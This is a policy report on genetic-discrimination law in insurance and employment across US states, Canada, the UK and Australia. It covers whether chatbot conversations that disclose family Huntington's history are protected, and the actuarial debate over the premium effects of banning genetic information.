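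Florida went further in 2020 with *An act relating to genetic information for insurance purposes*, which extended existing restrictions on health insurers to life and long-term care insurers. These insurers may not refuse or limit coverage, or charge a different premium, because of genetic information unless the person has been diagnosed with a related condition. The *2024 Florida Statutes* apply this rule to life insurers whose policies pay extra benefits for disability. The rule does not apply to some narrower products, such as dental and accident-only policies.

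But the statute text in Syfert's *Florida Statute 627.4301* (2026) defines genetic information as information derived from genetic testing. A Florida life insurer may not use a test showing that someone carries the Huntington's variant, but the law does not stop it from considering that the person's parent has the disease. Insurers can also read medical records and consider a diagnosis, even if a doctor made it using a genetic test.

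California passed a similar law on September 30, 2026, and it would normally take effect on January 1, 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1798* (2026), life and disability insurers may not ask for genetic information or ask whether an applicant or relative has taken a genetic test. They also may not consider someone's "decisions or actions relating to genetic testing". If an applicant told a chatbot that they had decided not to take a Huntington's test, an insurer could not hold that decision against them.

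The new law also lets an insurer seek genetic information only from an applicant's medical record, and only to rule out an adverse finding. The applicant must first give written consent or provide the result. Someone whose record mentions a parent's Huntington's could therefore offer a negative test result. This helps people who test negative, but it could pressure others to get tested. An insurer could not ask a data broker for test results that people had uploaded to a chatbot.

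Like Florida, however, California does not protect ordinary family history. The two approaches produce quite different results for the same conversation.

| What the chat reveals | Genetic information for an employer under GINA | Protected from a life insurer under California's new law |
|---|---|---|
| A parent has Huntington's disease | Yes | No |
| A parent tested positive before having symptoms | Yes | Yes |
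| The applicant asked a clinic for a predictive test | Yes | Yes |
| The applicant has had several weeks of low mood | No | No |
| A model infers that the applicant is probably depressed | No | No |

The omission of family history matters a great deal for Huntington's disease because an insurer that is allowed to consider a parent's diagnosis can tell without a genetic test that the applicant's risk is far above average.

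California's penalties are higher for deliberate or repeated misuse. For an ordinary violation, a court can order the insurer to pay up to $5,000 to the person whose information it misused, and the state can impose administrative penalties of up to $100,000 for each knowing violation. The American Council of Life Insurers opposed the bill in *Restricting Underwriting Could Cost California Taxpayers Billions* (2026), arguing that it would make private life and disability coverage less accessible.

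A 2021 California law bars companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers from giving customers' genetic data to insurers or employers, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The rule applies to testing companies, so a chatbot company is not bound by it merely because a customer uploads a test report to the chatbot.

Maryland's *Genetic Testing Protection Act* (2025) took effect in October 2025, but its meaning is less clear. The version that passed appears to forbid life, disability and long-term care insurers from using medical information, including genetic test results, only when it has no relationship to the cost of the risk. Insurers can demonstrate that relationship with actuarial evidence, which would probably be easy for the Huntington's variant. The state regulator nevertheless tells consumers that the ban is broader. It titles its web page *Life Insurance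 and Disability Income Insurance Cannot Use Genetic Test Results Against You* and describes the ban there as covering genetic information generally.

Another part of the Maryland act could matter more for chat logs. Life and disability insurers need a person's signed consent before they access "sensitive medical information", which includes genetic data but is not limited to it. The act does not define the phrase, but if a court decided that it covered health disclosures in a chat, an insurer could not secretly buy either the conversation about Huntington's or the one about low mood. An applicant could still give consent by signing a long application form that contains it.

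### Illinois and its lawsuits over family history

Illinois has produced far more litigation over family history. Inside Privacy's *Employers Beware New Wave of Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act Litigation* explains that the state's act uses HIPAA's definition of genetic information. Applicants and employees can sue under the act. The Chicago Business Litigation Lawyer Blog's *Articles Tagged with GIPA class action* describes a typical claim, in which a clinic that examines new staff for an employer asks about family illnesses on its standard form, and an applicant later sues the employer on behalf of everyone who filled it in. Each intentional violation can cost the employer $15,000, so using a routine form can become very expensive.

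Judges have disagreed about whether family history is enough on its own to support a claim. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed a claim over questions about diabetes, heart disease and kidney disease (Bloomberg Law's *Service Sanitation Job Applicant Can Pursue Genetic Privacy Suit*, 2025). Another judge had already let a case proceed in which a hospital system allegedly asked about relatives' psychological conditions, heart disease and asthma (Bloomberg Law's *Hospital Sisters Health System Must Face Genetic-Privacy Lawsuit*, 2025). An applicant's conversation about a parent's depression might therefore contain protected information, but one about their own depression would not.

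Employers have since won some important rulings. Daniel Henry, a contract technician at the drug company AbbVie, said a healthcare provider had asked about his family's medical history during an examination when he started work. Judge Manish Shah ruled for AbbVie in a March 2026 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Henry had not given the history, and Shah found that the alleged request was not a "condition of employment" (Maatman, Zmick and Ryan, 2026, *AbbVie Defeats Genetic Privacy Class Action*).

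Ten days later, another federal judge refused to let an applicant represent other United Airlines job-seekers. The applicant had based her case on the airline's consent form, but then testified that a technician had asked her the questions aloud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). That made her claim different from the other applicants' claims. Class actions over chat logs may be similarly difficult to bring, because each candidate's conversations would reveal different things.

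The Illinois act bans employers from "purchasing" genetic information as well as asking for it, which could cover purchases from data brokers. The ban applies only when an employer seeks the information as a condition of employment or in connection with a job application, and Shah's ruling shows that courts may hold plaintiffs to those conditions. A company that secretly bought a candidate's chats would not have required the candidate to do anything, so the candidate would have to argue that buying the data to screen applications counts as seeking it in connection with a job application.

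An Illinois appellate court held in 2025 that the act's underwriting rules cover only health insurance, and so rejected a proposed class action against State Farm's life insurance business (Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Defeats Bid to Revive Illinois Genetic Privacy Suit*, 2025). A 2026 bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2799*, would extend those rules to life, disability and long-term care insurers.

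Legislators introduced similar bills in New York, Minnesota and Rhode Island in 2026. One restriction in Rhode Island's *H 7861* (2026) covers genetic information collected, used or stored "for healthcare treatment". An insurer could argue that this restriction doesn't cover information someone typed into a general chatbot.

### Proposals to change federal law

US senators discussed genetic data and AI at a health committee hearing in early March 2026. The committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, raised the possibility that data someone shared with an AI tool could lead to discrimination against their relatives that gets around existing protections, according to PYMNTS's *Senators Demand Answers on AI and Health Data Privacy* (2026). He suggested a pop-up warning that would let people refuse to have their uploaded data used for marketing.

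A warning might help the person who uploads the data, but their relatives would not see it. If the 40-year-old's sibling agreed to share information about the same parent with a chatbot, that would also expose information about the 40-year-old. Thomas Keane, a senior official at the Department of Health and Human Services, told the senators that the department did not believe it could regulate data that patients had agreed to release. If that is right, Congress would have to act to extend federal health privacy protections to data that patients release to a chatbot.

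*Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues) proposes a larger reform that would define genetic data and the information inferred from it as a distinct category of sensitive data, extend GINA to that category, and create a single framework for everyone who collects or uses it. The category would include predictions a model makes from someone's DNA about their health, ancestry and social traits.

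This proposal would address an important weakness, since a law that protected only raw DNA could leave predictions made from it unprotected. But it applies to predictions made from genetic data, and chatbots usually make theirs from conversation. A model could infer the applicant's genetic risk of Huntington's from questions about a parent's unsteady walking, without any DNA. An inference of depression from messages about low mood would be even further from the proposed category.

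## How do Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia restrict genetic information?

Unlike GINA, the US federal statute, the rules in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia limit life insurers' use of genetic test results. But none of the three countries stops a life insurer from considering that the 40-year-old applicant's parent has Huntington's disease, or from using a model's estimate, based on ordinary conversation, that the applicant carries the gene variant. Only Australia clearly protects a chat in which the applicant mentions that a doctor advised a genetic test.

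| | Canada | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of rule | Criminal law, passed in 2017 | Agreement between government and insurers, published in 2018 | Statute, in force since October 8, 2026 |
| What it protects | Results of tests that analyse DNA, RNA or chromosomes | Results of predictive genetic tests | Results, and whether someone has had, plans to have or has been advised to have a test |
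| Policies | All insurance | All insurance, though it matters mainly for life, critical illness, income protection and private medical cover | Life insurance |
| Relatives' illnesses | Insurers may use them | Insurers may use them | Insurers may use the name of a diagnosed disease |
| Using a result with consent | Allowed with written consent | Allowed if the applicant volunteers a result that offsets family history | Allowed if the applicant volunteers the result, consents in writing and is no worse off |
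| Maximum penalty | C$1 million, five years in prison, or both | No statutory penalty | 5,000 penalty units, or more for a company |
| Review | None required | Every three years, next in 2028 | Every five years |

### Canada's criminal law

Canada's *Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2017) defines a genetic test as one that analyses DNA, RNA or chromosomes for purposes such as predicting disease. Nobody may require a person to take such a test, or to disclose the results of one, as a condition of providing a service or signing a contract, or turn a person away for refusing. These bans apply to "any person" and to contracts in general, so they cover insurance without mentioning it.

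A company also needs a customer's written consent to collect or use their test results. If a Canadian insurer bought chat logs and used a DNA report that an applicant had uploaded to a chatbot, it would commit a crime unless the applicant had consented. But the consent rule covers only the applicant's own results, so it would not stop the insurer from using a parent's test result mentioned in the same chat. The rule also does not require the insurer to use a result in the applicant's favour, so the insurer could apparently charge an applicant more for a bad result they had consented to its using.

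Canada's provinces normally regulate insurance contracts, so Parliament used its criminal law power to pass the Act. Quebec's government asked the province's Court of Appeal whether the Act was constitutional, and the court ruled that it was not, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act in July 2020 by five votes to four. *Call for Action*, an academic article, concludes that the ruling secured the Act's protections but that important areas under provincial and territorial law remain unprotected.

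Parliament changed federal labour law at the same time. Federally regulated employers may not use genetic test results when they hire, dismiss or promote people, according to a 2018 fact sheet from Sunnybrook, a Toronto hospital.

### The United Kingdom's agreement with insurers

British insurers follow the Department of Health and Social Care's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2018), an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers. Members of the association must accept it, and most other insurers have signed it. Insurers under the code promise never to pressure an applicant to take a genetic test, and to ignore results that come only from scientific research.

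Under the Code, insurers may ask for the results of diagnostic tests, which confirm or rule out a disease in someone who may already have symptoms. They may not ask for or consider the results of predictive tests, except that they may use a predictive test result for Huntington's disease if the person wants more than £500,000 of life insurance.

This exception affects few people. The UK government's latest three-year review, *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), reports that 93% of new life policies in 2024 were below the limit. Insurers have not applied to add another disease in over 20 years. Some respondents to a government consultation wanted to abolish the list of exceptions, including Huntington's, according to the Genomics Education Programme. The medical case for singling out Huntington's may also weaken. In an early trial cited in the review, a gene therapy slowed the disease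 by an average of 75% over three years, though the treatment was still in development.

Applicants can volunteer a good predictive result to offset a worrying family history. Insurers recorded 2,700 predictive results in 2024, up from 1,410 in 2010, but they did not record how many lowered someone's premium. Some applicants may have disclosed results they were entitled to keep private.

The government is reassured that insurers reported only five complaints about genetic test results in 2024. This is fairly weak evidence of compliance, since people can complain only if they know that an insurer used their result. The low number does fit the insurers' view that the Code protects them well enough and that they have little need to use more tests.

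The distinction between predictive and diagnostic tests is hard to apply. The consultation received 57 responses, and over 70% said they would not know how to classify some tests. The government is setting up a group of experts to review both definitions. In March 2026, it also amended the Code so that any application to extend the list of exceptions must take research and ethics into account.

### Australia's new ban

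Australia also began with an industry promise. Under a moratorium from 2019, life insurers could ask for genetic test results only when an applicant wanted cover above certain limits. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, lists these as A$500,000 for death or permanent disability, A$200,000 for critical illness and A$4,000 a month for income protection. A-GLIMMER, a Monash University monitoring project, reported in 2023 that the moratorium did not adequately prevent discrimination.

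Parliament passed a ban with no financial limits on April 1, 2026. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026) protects information about whether a person or any blood relative:

- has had a genetic test
- intends to have one
- has been recommended to have one

It also protects information about the tests themselves, including the results.

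Life insurers may still use the name of a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a blood relative, even if the doctor relied on a genetic test. The Australian Treasury's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026), which accompanied draft regulations, gives the example of Huntington's, a name used for both the disease and the gene variant that causes it. A positive test in someone without symptoms is protected, but a diagnosis based on symptoms is not.

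An insurer breaks the law if it makes a decision using a risk assessment for which anyone solicited or used protected information. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the insurer meant to break the law, or that the information changed the outcome. The maximum penalty is 60 penalty units for the criminal offence and 5,000 for the civil one. Those amounts are about A$20,000 and A$1.65 million at A$330 per unit, the value until a scheduled increase in July 2026. Companies can face higher maximums.

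An insurer can use a result that helps the applicant, but only if the applicant or their representative volunteered it and consented in writing. In court, the insurer has to produce evidence that it met these conditions. Offering an incentive to provide results counts as soliciting them, so an insurer that advertised a discount for good genetic results would probably break the law.

Jane Tiller, who leads A-GLIMMER, found a gap in the draft law. *Ban on the use of adverse genetic testing results in life insurance* (Tiller, 2025) describes insurers telling brokers that they would consider a client only after the client had taken a genetic test. Recommending a test counts as soliciting genetic information, but the insurer commits an offence only if it then makes a decision about a policy. An insurer that waits for the test may not have made a decision. Tiller wanted Parliament to cover decisions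 to delay an application, but it did not. In Canada, requiring a genetic test as a condition of getting insurance is itself a crime.

The Australian ban also does little for people who were already paying more because of a genetic test. It applies to an older policy only when the insurer decides whether to change it. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Comments* (2025) on the draft recommended that insurers remove extra charges and exclusions based on genetic tests from existing policies, without refunding past premiums.

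### A model's estimate that someone carries a gene

Suppose a model estimates from an applicant's questions about a parent's unsteady walking that the applicant probably carries the Huntington's variant. In Canada, this estimate would not be a genetic test result, because the model analysed messages rather than DNA, RNA or chromosomes. The British Code would not cover it either, because the applicant never took a test.

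In its latest review, the UK government observed that AI can make "highly accurate health predictions from existing data" without genetic tests, and that this raises questions about how to protect such inferences. It promised only to monitor developments. Researchers have not shown that predictions from chatbot conversations are this accurate, but insurers could use them even if they were inaccurate.

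Australia has the broadest definition of genetic testing. It includes analyzing proteins and other biological markers to "detect, infer or predict" gene variants. But the analysis has to begin with information from someone's body, so the definition would not cover an estimate based on messages about how a parent walks.

If an applicant uploaded a DNA report to a chatbot, the chatbot's explanation of it would probably count as genetic testing in Australia. Under the Australian Act, genetic testing includes any "analysis or interpretation" of information derived from a person's DNA, and the Act does not say that a laboratory has to do it.

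Tiller and the Australian Human Rights Commission both wanted the law to cover inferred genetic information. They were mainly worried about inferences from medical care. For example, someone who has had a colonoscopy every year since the age of 30 may have Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. Tiller's submission cites reports that Canadian insurers have tried, sometimes successfully, to get around their country's ban by inferring genetic information in this way. It names no insurers or cases, so it is hard to judge how often this happens.

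Parliament did not adopt either proposal. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Submission to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee* (2026) stated that the definition "does not include inferred genetic information". Tiller said more cautiously that the draft did not clearly cover such information. That caution has some basis, because if an insurer inferred from someone's colonoscopies that they had tested positive for Lynch syndrome, a lawyer could argue that the inference was information about a genetic test. That argument would not help someone who had never taken a genetic test.

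The two proposals would have treated chats differently. Tiller's would have covered genetic information inferred from "other information collected about an individual". It gave medical care as an example of such information, so it could also have included conversations. The Commission's wording refers to information about a person's ongoing medical care, which might cover a chat about colonoscopies but not one about how a parent walks.

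### A chat that mentions a doctor's advice

An applicant might tell the chatbot, "My doctor thinks I should have the Huntington's test." This shows that the applicant is probably at risk, but it contains no test result.

The Canadian Act does not protect the doctor's advice itself. It might help an applicant who refused the test, because a company may not turn someone away for refusing one, and this ban is not expressly limited to tests the company requested. The British Code's commitments cover taking tests and using their results, so they do not seem to protect a doctor's advice either.

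In Australia, the sentence is protected genetic information. The Act does not specify who has to recommend the test. If the applicant asked only about a parent's illness and the chatbot suggested a predictive test, the chatbot's reply might itself be protected. Chatbots could easily suggest one in conversations about hereditary diseases. The ban is only two months old, and no court seems to have considered the question.

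An Australian life insurer would therefore take a considerable risk by buying chat logs for underwriting. An insurer solicits protected information if it asks for "a kind of information" that includes protected information. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the government gave the example of an insurer that requests someone's full medical records, which might contain genetic test results. A request for someone's full chat log looks similar.

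An insurer might not avoid this by buying only a score. The ban covers anyone who assists with underwriting, so if a company used the doctor's advice to calculate a risk score for a life insurer, the insurer could be liable without seeing the chat. Liability would be less clear if a data broker produced the score for advertisers and later sold it to the insurer. The law firm Clyde & Co warns in *The Prohibition on Adverse Genetic Testing in Life Insurance* (2026) that insurers must also remove genetic test results embedded in automated tools and older systems.

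Under the Act, an applicant who does not mention a genetic test, or a doctor's advice to take one, has not misled the insurer. If the insurer later found this information in a chatbot conversation, it could not refuse to pay a claim merely because the applicant had not disclosed it.

### What this means for the 40-year-old

In all three countries, a life insurer could learn about the parent's Huntington's disease without a chat log, by asking the 40-year-old about their parents' health. It could then charge more or refuse cover because of the disease. Australia's industry code limits these questions to parents, children and siblings.

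The rules would make more difference if the applicant took a predictive test. If the result was negative, the applicant could volunteer it in any of the three countries to show that the family history no longer mattered. If it was positive, a British insurer could use it only if the applicant wanted more than £500,000 of life cover, an Australian insurer could not use it against the applicant, and a Canadian insurer could not demand it. The insurer could still consider the parent's diagnosis, but it would have to treat the applicant as someone who might carry the variant, even though the applicant knew that they did.

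As in the United States, these genetic rules do not protect the conversation about low mood. When the Australian ban passed, the Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) confirmed that insurers could still use signs and symptoms of illness.

### Does fear of insurers stop people from taking tests?

The main reason for the Australian ban was that people were avoiding genetic tests for fear of the effect on their insurance. There is fairly good evidence that some people do this, but it is much less clear how many.

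*Key issues*, a chapter of the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's 2026 report on the bill, describes a 2019 study of nearly 1,500 Australian adults. Over 80% were highly concerned that insurers might discriminate against them because of their genetic data. But people who express concern in a survey might still take a test their doctor recommends, especially if it could help prevent cancer.

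In another study in the committee's report, researchers in the state of Victoria offered genetic testing to members of families affected by bowel cancer. The share who declined more than doubled when the researchers told them that the test could affect their insurance. This is stronger evidence than a survey about worries because it recorded what people did, but it predates the 2019 moratorium. People may also react more strongly to a warning they receive just before deciding than to something they vaguely remember hearing about insurers.

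The A-GLIMMER project surveyed people who had taken or been offered genetic tests for diseases that begin in adulthood. Of the 367 respondents to a survey published in 2023, 89% had taken a test. The survey therefore mostly covered the concerns of people who had gone ahead with testing, and it would have missed many who avoided genetic services altogether. Only 16% of respondents knew about the moratorium, so even a strong one could not have reassured most of them.

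One person with several hereditary conditions told the Senate committee that they had considered genetic testing to guide their preventive care, but decided against it because of the insurance risk. They were also reluctant to join medical research. One such account cannot show how common the problem is, and people who write to a parliamentary inquiry probably feel more strongly about it than most. People may also have several reasons for avoiding a test, such as not wanting to know the result, and find insurance the easiest to explain.

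Genetic discrimination appeared to be rare in insurers' own figures. According to Tiller, the Council of Australian Life Insurers reported 90 decisions in 2022 against applicants because of genetic test results, less than 0.05% of all underwriting decisions. But most applicants had no genetic test result to disclose. A pension funds' association told the committee that in industry research from 2021, about 10% of people who disclosed a result got worse terms or were refused cover. Neither figure includes people who avoided a test or never applied for insurance, so fear of discrimination could have kept many people from testing even if insurers seldom acted on a result.

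The UK government has only anecdotal evidence that some people delay predictive tests because of insurance, and it plans to gather systematic evidence before its next review in 2028.

Australia's first review of its ban is due after October 2031. It must consider whether people have reasonable certainty about how insurers can use their genetic information, but it need not measure whether more people take tests or whether discrimination has fallen. Tiller wanted the law to make insurers collect data for the review, but Parliament left that out too.

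## Would a ban on using such information raise premiums for everyone?

A ban on using genetic test results would probably raise life insurance premiums by a few percent at most, if few people have taken tests and those with bad results buy fairly ordinary amounts of cover. No insurer appears to use chat logs to set prices yet, and if so, banning their use would not raise today's premiums. A law that also stopped insurers from asking about common conditions, such as depression, could raise premiums much more, because many applicants know they have one.

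### The actuaries' objection

Actuaries object to these bans because buyers would know more about their own risk than the insurer that sets the price. In an extreme example from *The Actuarial Relevance of Genetic Information* (Macdonald, 2011), a person close to death pays a first monthly premium of $20 for $100,000 of life cover and dies within the month. An insurer that could not ask about health would attract many such customers and have to recover its losses by charging its other customers more.

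People with bad genetic results have a weaker form of the same incentive. In *The Impact of Genetic Testing on Life Insurance Mortality*, a report for the US Society of Actuaries, Lombardo (2018) warns that they may buy as much cover as they can afford. They also have good reason to keep it, while customers who learn they carry no known dangerous variant may drop their policies, which would leave a less healthy group insured. Insurers will find it hard to measure the resulting losses if the law also stops them from recording who has taken a test.

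A small number of these customers could have a large effect on the cost of claims. Lombardo's model adds 19,319 of them a year to a US market that sells 10 million policies, an increase of 0.2%. But they buy large policies, die earlier and rarely cancel, so they raise the cost of claims on new policies by 4.4% to 7.4%.

Another argument against a ban is that it would be unfair, because an insurance contract traditionally requires both sides to disclose what they know about the risk. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries opposed compulsory testing in *Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2014) but insisted that existing results "must be shared with the insurer". Robert Pokorski, a doctor, had predicted in 1995 that without genetic information life insurance would need large cross-subsidies and premiums would become "intolerably high for most people". Macdonald (2024), in *Genetic testing and actuarial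 science*, calls this scenario a "doom spiral".

### What a hidden risk does to the price

A simple formula shows how much an insurer has to charge for each unit of cover if everyone pays the same price:

P = Σ (s × q × c) ÷ Σ (s × q)

For each group of customers, s is the group's share of all customers, q is the amount of cover each member buys, and c is the expected cost per unit of cover. P is the break-even premium, before expenses and profit.

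Suppose an ordinary customer buys 1 unit of cover and has an expected cost of 1. Another 1% of applicants know that they have five times the ordinary risk. If they buy normal amounts, the premium is:

(0.99 × 1 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 × 5) ÷ (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1) = 1.04

Ordinary customers pay 4% more than their expected cost. This increase is cross-subsidy alone, because nobody has changed how much they buy. If the high-risk 1% buy double, the premium is:

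(0.99 × 1 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 × 5) ÷ (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2) ≈ 1.08

Adverse selection accounts for the difference between 1.04 and 1.08. The table also shows a more common but milder risk, and what happens if high-risk people buy ten times the normal amount of insurance.

| Hidden risk | They buy normal amounts | They buy double | They buy ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of applicants have five times the risk | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.37 |
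| 10% of applicants have twice the risk | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.53 |

The common, milder risk costs ordinary customers more than the rare, severe one. The cost also depends heavily on how much insurance high-risk people buy, which is the hardest of these numbers to know in advance.

### Less cover instead of a higher price

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz set out the classic economic model of this problem in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). In their model, insurers cannot tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. If they all sell one policy at one price, a rival can offer slightly less cover for less money. Low-risk customers are more willing to accept this, because they are less likely to need the cover they give up. The rival therefore attracts them, and the original insurers lose money on the high-risk customers who remain.

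If the market in this model settles at all, it settles on two policies. High-risk people buy full cover at a price that matches their risk. Low-risk people buy a cheaper policy, with cover so limited that high-risk people do not want it. A ban on asking about risk would then not help high-risk people, who would still pay the full price, and would leave low-risk people underinsured.

An example adapted from *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban* (Hoy and Durnin, 2012) shows why this is difficult to apply to life insurance. Suppose one group has a 5% chance of dying within ten years and another has a 3% chance. An insurer could aim a $200,000 policy costing $10,000 at the first group and a $100,000 policy costing $3,000 at the second. But a high-risk person could buy the smaller policy from two companies and get $200,000 of cover for $6,000. Hoy and Durnin note that insurers commonly limit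 customers to one policy in disability insurance but not in life insurance.

Offering the two policies also stops working when high-risk people are rare, because most low-risk people would rather pay 4% extra for full cover than accept half the cover at a price that matches their own risk. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that their model has no stable outcome in that case. Hoy and Durnin expect real insurers to charge everyone the slightly higher price.

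### When a market unravels and when it settles

Macdonald uses home insurance to illustrate a spiral of rising premiums. Houses fall into four classes, with fair premiums of $50, $100, $1,000 and $2,500 depending on their construction and exposure to violent storms. The government then makes insurers charge every owner the average, $500. Many owners of safe houses drop their insurance, while owners of exposed houses who had found it too expensive now buy it. The average cost rises to $1,000, so insurers raise the price, and more owners of safe houses leave. Eventually only the riskiest houses may be insured.

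The same process can stop almost immediately. Suppose the 1% of applicants with five times the risk buy twice as much coverage, and every 1% added to the price drives away 1% of ordinary customers. The first price, 1.079, drives away about 8% of them. The insurer then needs 1.086 to break even, which drives away a few more, and the price settles at about 1.087. It would keep rising only if the hidden risk were much more common or severe, or if ordinary customers were much quicker to leave.

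If insurers may not price by age, it becomes a hidden risk on that scale. Hoy and Durnin give the example of Australia, where private health insurers could not charge older people more, and younger, healthier people chose the public system. By the late 1990s, membership had fallen to about 30% of the population. The government kept the single price but added subsidies, a tax surcharge on wealthier people without private cover and higher premiums for those who joined late, and many people came back. Age differs from genetic risk, however, because everybody knows their own age, while few people know that they carry a dangerous gene variant.

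A ban can raise premiums and still increase the share of expected losses that is insured. Guy Thomas, an actuary, argues in *Loss Coverage* (2017) that some adverse selection can be useful because it brings in the people most likely to suffer a loss. Suppose 10% of people have twice the ordinary risk, and half of each group buys insurance when prices match risk. Under a ban, 46% of ordinary people and 75% of high-risk people buy it, at a premium 1.15 times what ordinary people paid before. Slightly fewer people are insured, but insurance now covers 51% of the population's expected losses instead of 50%. If enough additional ordinary people dropped out, that share would fall below 50%.

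### Why estimates range from 0.1% to 50%

Researchers have mostly estimated the effect of genetic bans with models, and their results differ enormously.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner published two reports before the country passed its ban. In one, from 2011, the Heriot-Watt University actuary Macdonald concluded that people with variants such as the one for Huntington's have a strong reason to buy cover, but are so rare that the cost to a large, established market is very small. In the other, the economists Hoy and Durnin cited simulations in which hiding all single-gene disorders from insurers would raise prices by about 3% at most. They judged a ban "economically and socially desirable" for the near future, but warned that cheaper and more predictive tests could change that.

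The Canadian Institute of Actuaries reached the opposite conclusion. It commissioned a model from Bob Howard, one of its former presidents, who found that term life premiums could rise by 30% for men and 50% for women. (Term insurance covers a fixed number of years.)

| Estimate | What it measures | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Macdonald (2013), in *The Impact of Genetic Information on the Insurance Industry* | Cost as a share of UK premium income | About 0.1%, or just over 2% in small markets |
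| Hoy and Durnin | Price of insurance if people can hide any single-gene disorder | About 3% at most |
| Lombardo | Claims on new US life policies | 4.4% to 7.4% |
| Canadian Institute of Actuaries | Canadian term life premiums | 30% for men, 50% for women |

The most important difference between the estimates is the size of the policies they assume high-risk people buy. The estimate of 0.1% assumes normal amounts. Howard assumed ten times the average, according to Macdonald, and Lombardo assumed $700,000, over four times the average. The very large estimates depend on speculative buyers, who treat the policy as a bet and may even borrow to pay the premiums. Macdonald distinguishes them from precautionary buyers, who want to cover needs such as a mortgage or children.

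Before 2009, US investors speculated in life insurance by buying many policies on the lives of strangers in poor health. But Macdonald doubts that anyone could gamble successfully on genetic results. Insurers also ask people who want very large policies to justify the amount, which makes a policy for ten times the average amount hard to get.

Testing rates matter almost as much. Howard and Lombardo both assumed that one person in 30 takes a genetic test each year, or 10.7 million people in the United States. Lombardo looked for data to check this but found none suitable. He concedes that the rate may have been too high for 2018, but defends it as a possible average over the following 20 years as tests become cheaper. In Lombardo's model, halving both the testing rate and the size of the policies cuts the increase by 75%, to roughly 1% to 2%.

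Huntington's disease shows how the model works. Of the 10.7 million people tested in a year, about 533 carry the variant. Lombardo assumes that 47% of them are of an age to buy insurance, that 75% of those apply, and that insurers turn down 5% of applicants for unrelated reasons. Insurers would identify half of the remaining applicants from their family history. That leaves 89 policies, fewer than 1 in 200 of the policies the model adds. Most of the others come from more common conditions, including BRCA variants and inherited heart disease.

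Some of the medical assumptions may also be too pessimistic. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, is among the conditions that add most to claims in Lombardo's model. Macdonald points out that studies of this disease usually count resuscitated patients as deaths. Counting them as survivors reduces the death rate by nearly half, and a life insurer pays nothing when a customer survives. But Lombardo models only 13 conditions, and doctors will probably find more that matter.

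The models' results also measure different things. Lombardo rebuilt Howard's model and found that, in it, deaths among insured people aged 20 to 60 rose by 36% for men and 58% for women. But people with positive tests accounted for only 12% of total claims, measured in today's money. Few ordinary customers die before 60, so the same extra deaths are a much larger percentage increase at those ages than over a lifetime.

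None of these researchers was entirely detached. The Canadian actuaries were arguing against a ban, and Lombardo worked for Munich Re, which sells insurance to insurers. Advocates of bans have tended to cite the lower figures. *Should Australia Ban the Use of Genetic Test Results in Life Insurance?* criticises a 2017 paper for Australia's Actuaries Institute because it relied on worst-case assumptions. The criticism is fair for a forecast, although insurers need to know how bad the worst case would be.

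### A small group can still face a large increase

A ban may have a large effect on people with a family history of disease even if it has little effect on the market as a whole. *Welfare Effects of Banning Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market* (Hoy and Witt, 2007) simulated sales of ten-year life insurance to women who might carry BRCA variants. It found that the costs of a ban were generally modest, except among women whose family background put them at high risk of carrying a variant.

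Insurers in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia may still consider relatives' illnesses. They can group together applicants who have a parent with Huntington's disease, and that smaller group, rather than all policyholders, bears the cost of test results hidden from the insurer.

Suppose 100 people have an affected parent, and 50 of them carry the variant. Carriers have 10 times the ordinary risk of dying, the figure Lombardo uses for people who develop the disease. If nobody takes the test, the break-even premium for the group is 5.5 times the ordinary price. Now suppose 20 people take the test, and the 10 who get good results show them to the insurer to get the ordinary price. The remaining 90 people include all 50 carriers, so their premium rises to 6 times the ordinary price. If all 100 took the test, only carriers would withhold their results, and the insurer could charge them 10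 times the ordinary price without seeing any bad results.

A ban that lets people disclose favorable test results therefore protects people with a harmful mutation less as testing spreads. It still works fairly well for Huntington's, because most people at risk do not want to know whether they have the mutation. Hoy and Durnin cite research from several clinics in which only 9% to 20% of people at risk asked for a test, even when it was free and anonymous.

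### What people did after learning their risk

There is good evidence that some people buy more insurance, particularly long-term care insurance, when they learn of a genetic risk. In *Genetic Adverse Selection* (2010), Emily Oster and colleagues compared people at risk of Huntington's disease with the general population, and carriers of the variant with people who had tested negative. Carriers were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance.

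That is strong adverse selection, but it would barely change the premium. Suppose one person in 10,000 carries the variant, and carriers are five times as likely as other people to buy a policy and cost ten times as much to insure. By the formula above, the premium would rise by less than half of 1%.

APOE, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, could have a much larger effect because about a quarter of people carry the version that raises the risk. In *Genetic Testing for Alzheimer's Disease and Its Impact on Insurance Purchasing Behavior* (2005), Cathleen Zick and colleagues followed 148 participants in a randomised trial for a year. All had normal memory and thinking, and only some learned their APOE result. Those who learned they carried the riskier version were 5.76 times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as those who received no result. The researchers found no significant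 differences in health, life or disability insurance.

With only 148 participants, the figure of 5.76 is quite uncertain, and the study could easily have missed a smaller effect on life insurance. The participants had also volunteered to learn about their risk of Alzheimer's. But the contrast between products makes sense, because someone who expects to develop dementia may use long-term care insurance themselves, while life insurance pays only their heirs. Zick and colleagues had also found in an earlier study that women who tested positive for BRCA1 mutations did not buy more life insurance than women who had not been tested.

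### What has happened since the bans

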